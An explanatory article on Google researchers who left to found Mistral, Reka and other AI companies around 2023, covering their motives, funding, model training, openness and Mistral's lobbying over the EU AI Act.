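# Google researchers who founded Mistral, Reka and other AI companies in 2023

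## Who left Google to found AI model companies around 2023?

In 2022 and 2023, several researchers left Google's two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, to found companies that train large language models. The best known are Mistral AI in Paris, whose chief executive is Arthur Mensch, and Reka in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose founders include Dani Yogatama, Yi Tay and Cyprien de Masson d'Autume. Mensch later became prominent in public debates about how the European Union should regulate AI and whether AI could threaten humanity's survival.

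A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable machines. A company can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight (founders and journalists often say "open source"), or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface called an API. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them, which is so expensive that a new company needs tens of millions of dollars before it has anything to sell.

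### Google's two laboratories

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for $400 million. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, an article for the start-up news site Sifted, Smith (2023) describes a laboratory that hired heavily from universities and had run largely independently of Google until shortly before. DeepMind's best-known results were AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Google Brain developed within Google, closer to its products. In 2017 researchers there published "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since.

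Both laboratories had built large language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT made one available to the general public as a chatbot, and within months the research had become a business. By Smith's account, OpenAI was on track for more than $1 billion of revenue in 2023. Investors put more than $4 billion into AI companies in Europe (counting Britain and Israel) and $25 billion in the United States in the first months of that year, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom in The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023).

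In April 2023 Google announced that Brain would merge with DeepMind. The new laboratory, Google DeepMind, had to build a product, the language model Gemini. This changed the job for people who had come to do something like academic research on an industrial budget. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding the company Finster AI, told Smith that morale was low among some frontier-research staff, who felt that the work they had come for was no longer the priority. Jayakumar himself thought Google was right to change and said it had never moved faster. A former research scientist said he left partly because he doubted whether his projects would survive. People from Brain also resented the merger for a long time. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving for the rival laboratory Anthropic after seven years, and named Brain's absorption into DeepMind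 as the most important change.

The merger does little to explain why the founders of Reka and Mistral left, though, because the timing doesn't fit. Yogatama and de Masson d'Autume left DeepMind in 2022. Tay wrote his farewell to Brain in early 2023, and Mensch was already setting up Mistral in the month the merger was announced, if not earlier. The founders gave different reasons for leaving. The merger matters more for the people who were still at Google when it happened, including those who left later that year.

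Those departures did increase. Smith used LinkedIn profiles to count sixteen former DeepMind staff who had launched ventures in the year to November 2023, up from seven the year before. The numbers are small, and they cover every kind of venture, from Jayakumar's Finster AI to companies that train general-purpose models. Smith also counted ventures by launch date, so someone who left DeepMind before ChatGPT could still fall into the later year. The count suggests only that founding a company had become a more common next step for DeepMind researchers. This had been common among Google researchers generally for some time, and earlier leavers had founded Character.AI, Cohere and Adept.

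### Mensch and the Chinchilla paper

Mensch is the only one of Mistral's three founders who came from Google. According to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, a profile on an investor's research site, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris from 2018 to 2020 and then worked at DeepMind on making models more efficient. One of his projects there was Retro, a language model that looks up relevant passages in a large store of text while it writes. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) reports that he spent nearly three years at DeepMind.

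Mensch's best-known work from those years is the "Chinchilla" paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). He is one of four people who share equal credit for it, out of 22 authors. The paper found that developers had been making their models too large for the compute they used and training them on too little text. As compute increases, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

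Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. With the same compute, a model a quarter of the size can therefore be trained on about four times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and estimated the best trade-off in three separate ways. All three estimates were close to an even split, in which ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times larger trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

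*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, with the qualification that it finds the best model for a fixed *training* budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now often train them on far more text than the rule would give. Knowing how to get good results from a smaller model was very valuable to a company with a fraction of Google's compute, and few people had that knowledge. Antoine Moyroud, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led Mistral's first funding round, told the Financial Times that 80 to 100 people in the world had the founders' level of experience.

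He was talking about all three founders, and the other two came from Meta. Guillaume Lample had studied at École Polytechnique in the same year group as Mensch. At Meta he led the development of LLaMA, the company's most advanced large language model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania*, though École Polytechnique calls him one of the model's creators. Timothée Lacroix was also a researcher at Meta. So Mistral owed at least as much to Meta's language-model work as to Google's. It also had Cédric O, formerly France's digital minister, as an adviser.

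### The founders of Reka

Yogatama, who became Reka's chief executive, also came from Google. He completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 and was a research scientist at DeepMind from 2016 to 2022, according to *Dani Yogatama*, a speaker biography from SXSW London. Between his doctorate and DeepMind, he worked at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu. The Decoder's *Generative AI startup Reka emerges from stealth with $58 million* lists AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, among his projects.

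De Masson d'Autume, Reka's first chief technology officer, was an engineer at DeepMind over the same years and worked on Gopher, the large model that Chinchilla outperformed. He also worked on AlphaCode, which writes programs to solve problems from programming contests. AlphaCode generated a very large number of candidate programs for each problem, filtered them, and grouped the rest before choosing which to submit. It performed at about the level of the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). AI systems have since gone far past that level, but in 2022 it was new for a program to solve unseen problems of this kind.

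Tay, Reka's chief scientist, came from Google Brain. He joined Google in 2019 straight from his doctorate and recalls in *Leaving Google Brain* that he spent most of his 3.3 years there as the "lone researcher in the Singapore office". Google Research lists him as first author of UL2, a paper that proposed a single method for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Researchers had tended to choose different methods depending on what they wanted the model to do. Tay also worked on PaLM 2, the large language model that Google released in 2023.

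Reka also had founders from Meta. ETCentric's *Reka AI Raises $58 Million to Customize LLMs for Enterprise* lists Baidu as another of the founders' former employers, perhaps only because Yogatama worked there.

### Other companies of 2023

Several more Google researchers founded model companies in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI Researcher Who Helped Write Landmark Paper Is Leaving Google* (2023) reports that Llion Jones, who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" with seven others, told Bloomberg that July he was leaving Google Japan after a decade to start a company. He founded Sakana AI in Tokyo with David Ha, who had earlier worked at Google Brain, among others. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who also co-wrote the paper, founded Essential AI. They fit this group only loosely because they had left Google in 2021 and had already helped found Adept. Former DeepMind researchers started Uncharted Labs,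 which took the name of its product, Udio. It develops models that make music from written descriptions, whereas Mistral develops language models.

### Founding dates, funding and present position

Mistral and Reka announced their first large funding rounds in June 2023, two weeks apart, and have since grown to very different sizes.

| Company | Founders from Google | Founded | First announced funding | Position in late 2026 |
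|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch (DeepMind) | April 2023 by its own account; others say February or May | €105 million, June 2023, at a valuation of €240 million | Independent; valuation of about €21 billion; sells open-weight and proprietary models |
| Reka | Dani Yogatama and Cyprien de Masson d'Autume (DeepMind), Yi Tay (Google Brain) | 2022, probably July | $50–60 million, June 2023, at a valuation of about $300 million | Valuation of over $1 billion in July 2025; merged with Moonvalley in June 2026; works on AI for robots and other physical systems |

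Sources disagree on when Mistral was founded. The company dates its founding to April 2023, its first employee to 5 June and its first funding round to 13 June. École Polytechnique gives February, in a December article that also puts the launch eight months earlier, which would be April. A Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times on 14 June called the company four weeks old. The sources may differ only because they date the company from different events, such as the founders' agreement to start it, its registration or the first day of work. The idea was older, since Mensch said that he and his co-founders had begun discussing advances in generative AI in 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release.

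ETCentric dates Reka's founding to July 2022, and Reuters and Bloomberg also give 2022. If July is right, Reka was founded four months before ChatGPT's release, so its first founders were not responding to the boom that followed, though they did raise money during it. Tay joined them only after leaving Google in 2023.

Reports differ on the size of Reka's first funding. Hu (2023), in the Reuters report *AI model startup Reka raises $50 million led by DST Global Partners*, gives $50 million, The Decoder gives $58 million, and Reka's *Announcing our $60M funding to Build Generative Models and Advance AI Research* (2023) gives $60 million. Reuters called its figure a "fresh round", so the larger totals may include earlier money. Yogatama said that Reka, which had no revenue yet, would spend the funds on computing power from the chip maker Nvidia and on a business team.

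Mistral had no product in June 2023, when it raised €105 million in what was then Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first round from institutional investors). The law firm Orrick (2026), which advised Mistral throughout, lists later rounds of €385 million in December 2023, €600 million in June 2024, €1.7 billion in September 2025 and €3 billion in September 2026. Including the seed round, the total is about €5.8 billion. Samsung Electronics led the latest round, and its co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's. The round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026).

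Mistral is large for a European company but small for its industry. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, that it was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Mistral had more than 125 customers, and Anthropic's valuation was then almost 40 times as high. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* presented the September funding as an answer to doubts that Mistral was falling hopelessly behind American and Chinese developers. The funding can pay for the compute to catch up, but it doesn't show that Mistral has caught up.

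Digital Today reports that the data company Snowflake, an early investor in Reka, considered buying it for $1 billion in 2024, but the deal fell through, and that Reka later moved away from frontier models (the most capable of their day) towards image and video software for businesses. In July 2025, Reka raised $110 million from investors including Nvidia and Snowflake. The investment more than tripled its valuation, to over $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake, Nvidia Back New Unicorn Reka AI in $110 Million Deal* (2025).

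In June 2026 Reka announced its merger with Moonvalley, which brought in two more former DeepMind researchers, Mateusz Malinowski and Mikołaj Bińkowski. Both had contributed to the work behind Google's video generator Veo. The combined company works on "physical AI", models meant to perceive and act in the physical world. Intended uses include robots, wearable devices and autonomous defence systems. Yogatama is still chief executive, and Tay is back at Google DeepMind, working on Gemini.

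## Why did they leave, and did they get what they wanted?

The founders mostly talked about what they hoped to do next and complained little about Google. Mensch came closest to a complaint when he told Smith in 2023 that he had left DeepMind because it was "not innovative enough". Perhaps he meant that DeepMind was slow to turn research into something people could use, as other former employees said more plainly. He is unlikely to have meant that it produced no new research, since he had helped write the Chinchilla paper there.

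Mensch gave a fuller account in Gil's *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, an interview from 2024. He said all three founders had long thought about starting a company and were "waiting for the hour", which came with GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. They realised that they could hire a good team from the first day. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, he described three friends of ten years who saw that the field was accelerating and that this gave them a chance to start a company in France and develop leading models faster. If the founders were already waiting for a good moment, DeepMind's failings can explain only part of Mensch's decision, and the boom probably explains its timing.

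Mensch also wanted to find out whether a company could pay for research by selling its own models. He told Gil that the few industrial laboratories doing such research relied on the income of large cloud companies, and he called Mistral an experiment in working without that funding.

Openness was another reason, though it is hard to separate from recruitment. In May 2024 TIME asked Mensch how Mistral had drawn so many researchers away from richer companies such as Meta. He said that they, like the founders, preferred the earlier days when information circulated freely, and wanted to push the field back towards that. He also said Mistral existed to put AI "in the hands of everyone". He may well have believed this, but openness was also something he could offer recruits. Mistral probably couldn't match the pay at the largest laboratories, according to Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies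 IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, and Mensch told her that open source had been "a great advantage" in hiring scientists.

### Yogatama's and Tay's reasons

Yogatama started Reka and later recruited Tay. In Cerebral Valley's *Reka AI*, an interview from about early 2025, Yogatama said he wanted AI to benefit as many people as possible and thought Reka was the best way to achieve that. He also wanted to try something different after a long time at a big technology company.

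At the company's launch, the founders had given a more commercial reason. According to TechCrunch's *Reka emerges from stealth to build custom AI models for the enterprise* (2023), they had realised while working on systems such as AlphaCode and Google's chatbot Bard that one large model would not suit every use. Some of this must be hindsight, because Google announced Bard in February 2023, months after Yogatama and his first co-founders had started Reka. Bard could have influenced only Tay's decision. The explanation was also a sales pitch, since Reka was selling smaller models adapted to each customer's data.

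The business plan does seem to have come early. In *Custom AI models for the enterprise*, Rob Toews, a partner at Reka's first investor, Radical Ventures, recalls spending several months working with Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and their co-founder Qi Liu on strategy, products and how to sell them before they started the company. That puts their planning in the first half of 2022.

Tay took much longer to decide. He said in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, that Yogatama kept asking him for more than six months and that he didn't want to do it at first. By March 2023 he had finished his part of PaLM 2 and felt ready for something new. He wanted the experience of being a co-founder. He said he "was happy at Google, actually" and wouldn't have left for another company's lab, because that would have been like working at Google again.

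This is the most believable explanation any of the founders gave. Tay was still Reka's chief scientist when he said it, and a grievance against Google would have made a better founding story. His 2023 farewell post contains no complaint either, but that is weaker evidence because he was unlikely to criticise people he hoped to hire. He ended the main text by inviting readers to join his next venture, and he thanked Yogatama for comments on the draft.

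### Other complaints, safety and money

Some people who left DeepMind did complain, one that it was too slow to become a product company and another that it was becoming one too quickly. The first, a founder whom Smith doesn't name, said that a large listed company worries a great deal about releasing anything imperfect, and that outside Google he or she could get feedback and improve a product much faster. The second, the former research scientist who doubted that his projects would survive, asked what would happen to "these fundamental research programmes" once managers wanted more commercial results.

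The founders of Uncharted Labs, David Ding, Charlie Nash and Yaroslav Ganin, were among those who wanted to move faster. The Decoder, summarising a report in The Information, links their departure to bureaucracy and Google's slowness in turning research into products, both made worse by the merger. This account of their motives comes from a journalist, not from the three men.

None of these people said that they left because Google was handling AI unsafely. Yogatama came closest when he told TechCrunch that Reka wanted to bring AI's benefits to the world "in a responsible way", but that is too general to count as a reason for leaving. The unnamed founder complained of almost the opposite, that Google was too cautious. By contrast, David Silver, a leading researcher on AlphaGo who left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, told friends that he wanted to recover the "awe and wonder" of the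 hardest problems. He saw superintelligence, AI smarter than any human, as the biggest of them, according to Fortune (2026).

None of the founders gave money as a reason either. An investor told Smith that recruiters were calling DeepMind researchers about salaries of $700,000 or $800,000, so a researcher who only wanted a rise could get one without founding a company. But a founder's shares could be worth far more than a salary. Investors had valued both Mistral and Reka in the hundreds of millions before either had revenue. People seldom say in interviews that they want to get rich, particularly when they are hiring and raising funds, so we can infer very little from the founders' silence about it.

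### How fast they released models

Mistral built its first model, Mistral 7B, quickly. Mensch told Gil that it took about four months, and Smith says three. The model came out in late September 2023, nearly four months after Mistral's first employee started work and more than five after the company's stated founding date. In that time the team collected its training data, wrote its training code and went from no GPUs (the chips that most companies use for training) to about 500. Mensch credited the speed to small groups of about five people, and said there were "not a lot of holidays". He told TIME that Mistral spent a little over €25 million in its first twelve months.

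Choosing a small model also helped Mistral. Many developers were building on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which Mensch thought could be much better. A small model also suited the founders' experience and let a new company release something useful without matching OpenAI's largest models.

Mensch had called DeepMind "not innovative enough", but Mistral was slow to start its own research. He admitted to Gil that the team had mostly worked on production and was short of the compute it needed for exploratory work. He had also expected to still be writing code after a year, but he wasn't. In March 2025 he told Goldman that Mistral, which by then had 200 employees, including 60 researchers, was hiring more people for fundamental research without an immediate product in view. Goldman found it unclear how Mistral would pay for them.

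Reka had a harder first year. Tay left Google around the start of April 2023, but most of the chips that Reka had rented didn't arrive until December, because Nvidia's new H100 was in short supply. Until then the company made do with about 500 of the older A100s. It still previewed an assistant in October, as ETCentric's *Yasa-1* (2023) reports. It released Reka Flash, a model with 21 billion parameters, in February 2024 and the larger Reka Core in April.

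The chips were often faulty when they did come. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Tay calls renting them a "hardware lottery" because two clusters from the same supplier could differ greatly, and Reka couldn't tell in advance which kind it would get. A large training run spreads one model across many servers, called nodes, each with several GPUs. The nodes have to exchange results at every step, so if one fails, the whole run stops. If each node had a 1% chance of failing on any given day, a run on 60 nodes would have about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of getting through the day, and a run on 125 nodes about a 28% chance. Some of Reka's clusters were much worse than that and failed every few hours.

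Engineers limit the damage by regularly saving the model's state so they can restart from the last save. But each save takes time, perhaps half an hour for a 20-billion-parameter model on a slow file system, by Tay's rough recollection. Saving too often slows the run and fills up the storage, but engineers lose more work in each failure if they save too rarely. Reka's staff also took turns watching the runs. Tay told Latent Space that suppliers might refund only the broken node, though every other node had stopped with it.

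Tay had not had this kind of trouble at Google. He once accidentally left a job running there for a month, and it trained the 20-billion-parameter version of UL2 without failing. Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, but he suspected that the skill of the people maintaining them mattered more than the chips.

A shortage of compute also changed how Reka ran its experiments. A large laboratory can test design choices on a model with 1 billion parameters, then carry the best over to models with 8 billion, 64 billion and so on. It can also change one thing at a time to see its effect. Reka didn't have enough compute for that many runs, so its researchers did a few small tests, then changed many variables at once and relied on instinct. Tay calls these "Yolo" runs, after "you only live once". When one goes wrong, it is hard to tell which change caused the problem. Tay thinks they worked because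 he and his colleagues had trained so many models in earlier jobs. If he is right, Reka's speed depended partly on what its staff had learned using other companies' compute.

Reka showed in 2024 that a small team with the right experience could come close to the leaders. In May its Core model entered in seventh place on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, though that ranking is now long out of date. By Latent Space's account, Reka then had about 20 employees, no more than five of whom worked on pre-training, and some $60 million in funding. Google's paper on Gemini, by comparison, had 950 co-authors. Yogatama told Cerebral Valley that Reka had trained each of its models for less than $10 million.

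Google released Gemini in December 2023, eight months after announcing the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, but Gemini was a much larger undertaking than Mistral 7B, so the comparison doesn't show that Google would have been slower to release a similar model. The founders gained the freedom to build a smaller model and release it when they liked. Keeping up has since been harder. In October 2026, Mistral's newest model, Large 4, scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

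### How open the companies became

Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B and then, in December 2023, those of the larger Mixtral 8x7B. It introduced its first commercial models the same month. In February 2024 it added Mistral Large, which it also sold through Microsoft's cloud, but it did not release that model's weights. Critics said the company had abandoned its principles.

Mensch told TIME "this is not something that we changed on" and said Mistral had always intended to offer leading open models alongside some paid premium features. The dates partly support him, since paid models appeared within about three months of the first open one. But "premium features" understates what Mistral was holding back. Mensch had told Gil a little earlier that the closed models were "much stronger" than the open ones and that selling them sustained the business. Some paying customers did receive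 the weights and could modify them, which was more than OpenAI offered.

If the aim was to restore the free exchange of information among scientists, Mistral also falls short because it doesn't publish the data it trains on. Mensch told TIME that the way it selects and treats data is a large part of its intellectual property, which a small company has to protect. "It's as open as you can be," he told Goldman, while acknowledging some trade secrets. DeepMind had done nearly the reverse with Chinchilla, publishing the method in detail but withholding the weights. Mistral's kind of openness is more useful to a developer who wants a model to build on, but a researcher who wants to know how to train one may learn more from the Chinchilla paper.

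Mistral has since become more open with its best work. By March 2025 it was advertising on a Silicon Valley billboard that most of its models were "actually" open, a dig at Meta, whose licences are more restrictive. The Apache 2.0 licence Mistral uses lets anyone use, change and sell a model. The clearest change came with Large 4, its largest and most capable model. Mistral offered it through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October and said it was committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly. Anyone can download Large 4, which wasn't true of the original Mistral Large when it was released in February 2024. Few people can run it at home, though, because its trillion parameters take up about a terabyte of memory even at one byte each.

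Mistral's case for openness has also shifted towards its customers' concerns. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that businesses in regulated industries worry about losing access to closed models. They had reason to worry, since an American export-control order had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks that June. In July Mensch warned companies that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, points out that this argument gives companies a reason to buy Mistral's own products. It may still be right, but it differs from the argument about scientists sharing their work.

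Reka never made openness its mission. In 2024 it charged for API access to its three main models. Willison's *llm-reka* lists prices from 40 cents per million input tokens for the smallest to $10 for Core. Customers could also run the models on their own machines. In March 2025 Reka released the weights of Reka Flash 3, a 21-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to labindex's *Reka*. When Reka announced its merger with Moonvalley in June 2026, it offered business partners early access to its platforms and made no promise about weights.

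Tay doubted that grassroots open-source work could keep up with the large laboratories. He told Latent Space that he had nothing against open source and had contributed to it, but he distinguished between a company like Meta, which trains a model at great expense and then gives away the weights, and independent developers working together. He thought too many of these developers took someone else's model, trained it a little further on text from GPT-4, renamed it and claimed a quick win. Those variants faded once it became clear that they couldn't climb the LMSYS leaderboard. His objection doesn't apply to Mistral, which trains its own models and, like Meta, gives away the weights.

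### Tay's return to Google

Tay went back to Google in late 2024, after about 18 months away. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, he gives much the same reason he had given for his earlier hesitation: he saw himself as a scientist above all. He was proud of Core, said he had learned a lot about business and infrastructure outside Google, and described the whole period as a good sabbatical. Google had also made it easy to return. His former manager, Quoc Le, and a recruiter had kept in touch throughout, and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, had dinner with him in Singapore. He rejoined under Le as a senior staff research scientist.

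Tay left Google to find out what it was like to co-found a company, and he did. He had never wanted to escape Google, so his return was not a failure. It does suggest that someone who cares most about research may be better off at a large laboratory, at least if the alternative is unreliable chips. In *2025 introspections*, Tay (2025) writes that he was happy to be back with Google's TPUs and infrastructure. That year he co-led the training of the Gemini model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and was building a new Google DeepMind team in Singapore.

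## What did Mistral want from the EU AI Act, and what did it get?

While Mistral was building its first models, the European Union was finishing the AI Act. Mistral wanted the law to regulate products built with AI models rather than the companies that make the models. The final law did regulate model makers, but Mistral's duties under it were light, and Mensch soon called them manageable.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

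The European Commission drafts EU laws, then negotiates the final text with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones in areas such as education and employment, and required transparency for some others. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up at most 5% to 15% of AI applications. Under the draft, a company that only supplied a model for someone else's product had to do little more than cooperate with the product's maker.

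That scheme didn't suit a foundation model, which has no single use. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. It extended some high-risk duties to makers of general-purpose systems, but a maker could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. Parliament went much further in June 2023. It wanted the makers of all foundation models to test for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, to reduce those risks with help from independent experts, and to document any that remained.

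Spain, which was chairing the Council, then proposed a two-tier compromise. All makers would have to document their models, and only makers of the most capable ones would face tougher duties such as outside audits. The idea came partly from defenders of open-source AI. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) says the group had suggested something similar in July, together with Hugging Face, GitHub and others, because independent developers couldn't have met Parliament's demands.

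On 10 November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, described in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Makers would publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model can and can't do. A governance body might check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. Open Future pointed out that "mandatory self-regulation" is a contradiction.

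### The programming-language argument

In a public statement that month, part of which Willison (2023) quoted, Mensch compared a model to C, a general-purpose programming language. He argued that people can write malware in C, but governments respond by banning malware and making networks more secure, not by regulating the language. Mensch saw language models as a more abstract way of programming computers and wrote that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". The three governments made the same distinction in their paper, which placed the risks in applications of AI and not in the technology.

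Mensch wanted regulation to apply to AI products rather than to the underlying technology. In an interview that TubeGraph summarises, he said this would make models safer too. Regulators would require the maker of a medical chatbot, for example, to show that the product works properly and safely. The maker would need a model it could control and test to do that, so it would look for a supplier that offered one. Mensch called this "second order pressure" on model makers. He also thought that regulating the technology directly would favour large companies, which can send "an army of lawyers" to influence regulators and standards bodies.

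Mistral had already put this division of responsibility into practice. It released Mistral 7B in autumn 2023 with no moderation. The model could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's, OpenAI's and Google's models refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the safest approach was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it what not to answer. He saw the second step as a job for application makers, though he accepted that companies like Mistral should give them the tools.

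### Where the analogy breaks down

The bomb instructions show the main weakness of the comparison with C. A programmer must already know how to write malware before writing it in C, whereas Mistral 7B supplied the knowledge needed to make a bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* similarly says that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens.

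Mistral's model also went directly to the person asking questions, with no application maker in between. Second-order pressure comes from customers who want a safe model, but someone who wants a harmful answer can download the weights. The Future of Life Institute added that companies such as OpenAI already treat their models as products by charging for access. Mistral began charging for access too in December 2023. By Mensch's reasoning, a model that a company sells directly to users should come under product-safety rules.

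Other critics were more concerned about ordinary faults. Bias in a model's training data can carry over into every application built on the model, whatever the application makers do. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that it is better to fix an error once in the model than a thousand times in deployment. Economists call the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider", and for many faults that is the model maker. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis objected that the three governments' plan would move the costs of compliance and liability onto thousands of small companies and public agencies.

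Many of those small companies agreed with the critics. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 businesses, wanted legal requirements for foundation models. This was awkward for Mensch, whose argument relied on customers like these to put pressure on model makers.

Documentation alone is unlikely to have ruined Mistral, though the cost estimates don't settle the matter. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, reviewed a list of possible disclosures and judged that most would cost very little because developers already had the information. It left out legal fees, which may be what a small company worries about most. Hacker cited an estimate that compliance would add about 1% to development costs for models somewhat below GPT-4's level.

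Part of the analogy still holds. The maker of a general model can't foresee every use, and an answer that is harmless in one application may be dangerous in another. So rules for products are needed in any case, and the Future of Life Institute accepted that application makers must address the risks of their own uses.

Open weights complicate both sides' arguments. Hacker noted that users can easily remove a downloadable model's safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. If so, requiring Mistral to train Mistral 7B to refuse dangerous questions would have done little to stop a determined user. A rule for applications wouldn't stop that user either, so regulators would have to consider whether the weights should be released at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called for independent assessment before a foundation model goes on the market,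 followed by a staged release. Hacker wanted to ban fully open releases above a certain level of capability. Mensch's argument works reasonably well for a faulty chatbot, because regulators can find and fine its maker, but poorly for deliberate misuse of a model that anyone can download.

### The lobbying and the Microsoft deal

Mistral had remarkable access to government for a company with 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the state had made an announcement based on it the next.

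Cédric O led the lobbying. As France's digital minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe's rules ended up different from those of the United States. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, and he argued that it could kill Mistral. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* describes the same fear for European AI start-ups in general. That summer Mistral opened a Brussels office with O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023).

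O also had a financial interest in Mistral. The chair of a French parliamentary inquiry describes him as a co-founder and shareholder from April 2023 who advised on public affairs until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Mensch, testifying the day before, named only Lample and Lacroix as his co-founders. Corporate Europe Observatory says that France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told O publicly that former officials should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

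It is hard to say how much difference Mistral made. Polu's remark suggests that start-ups had influence in Paris. But Germany had its own company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. Large American companies were lobbying as well.

The criticism grew in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Mistral had presented itself as Europe's chance to avoid depending on American companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work", so they overlapped with the lobbying, according to *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

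The overlap is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Microsoft directed the campaign. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, from the French think tank IRIS, makes a criticism that is easier to support: the concessions France and Germany won mainly helped open-source models, and Mistral then turned towards proprietary ones.

### What the Act requires

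Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. They rejected self-regulation and kept two tiers of binding duties for makers of "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for foundation models. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model under a free licence | Any model with systemic risk |
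|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for application makers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

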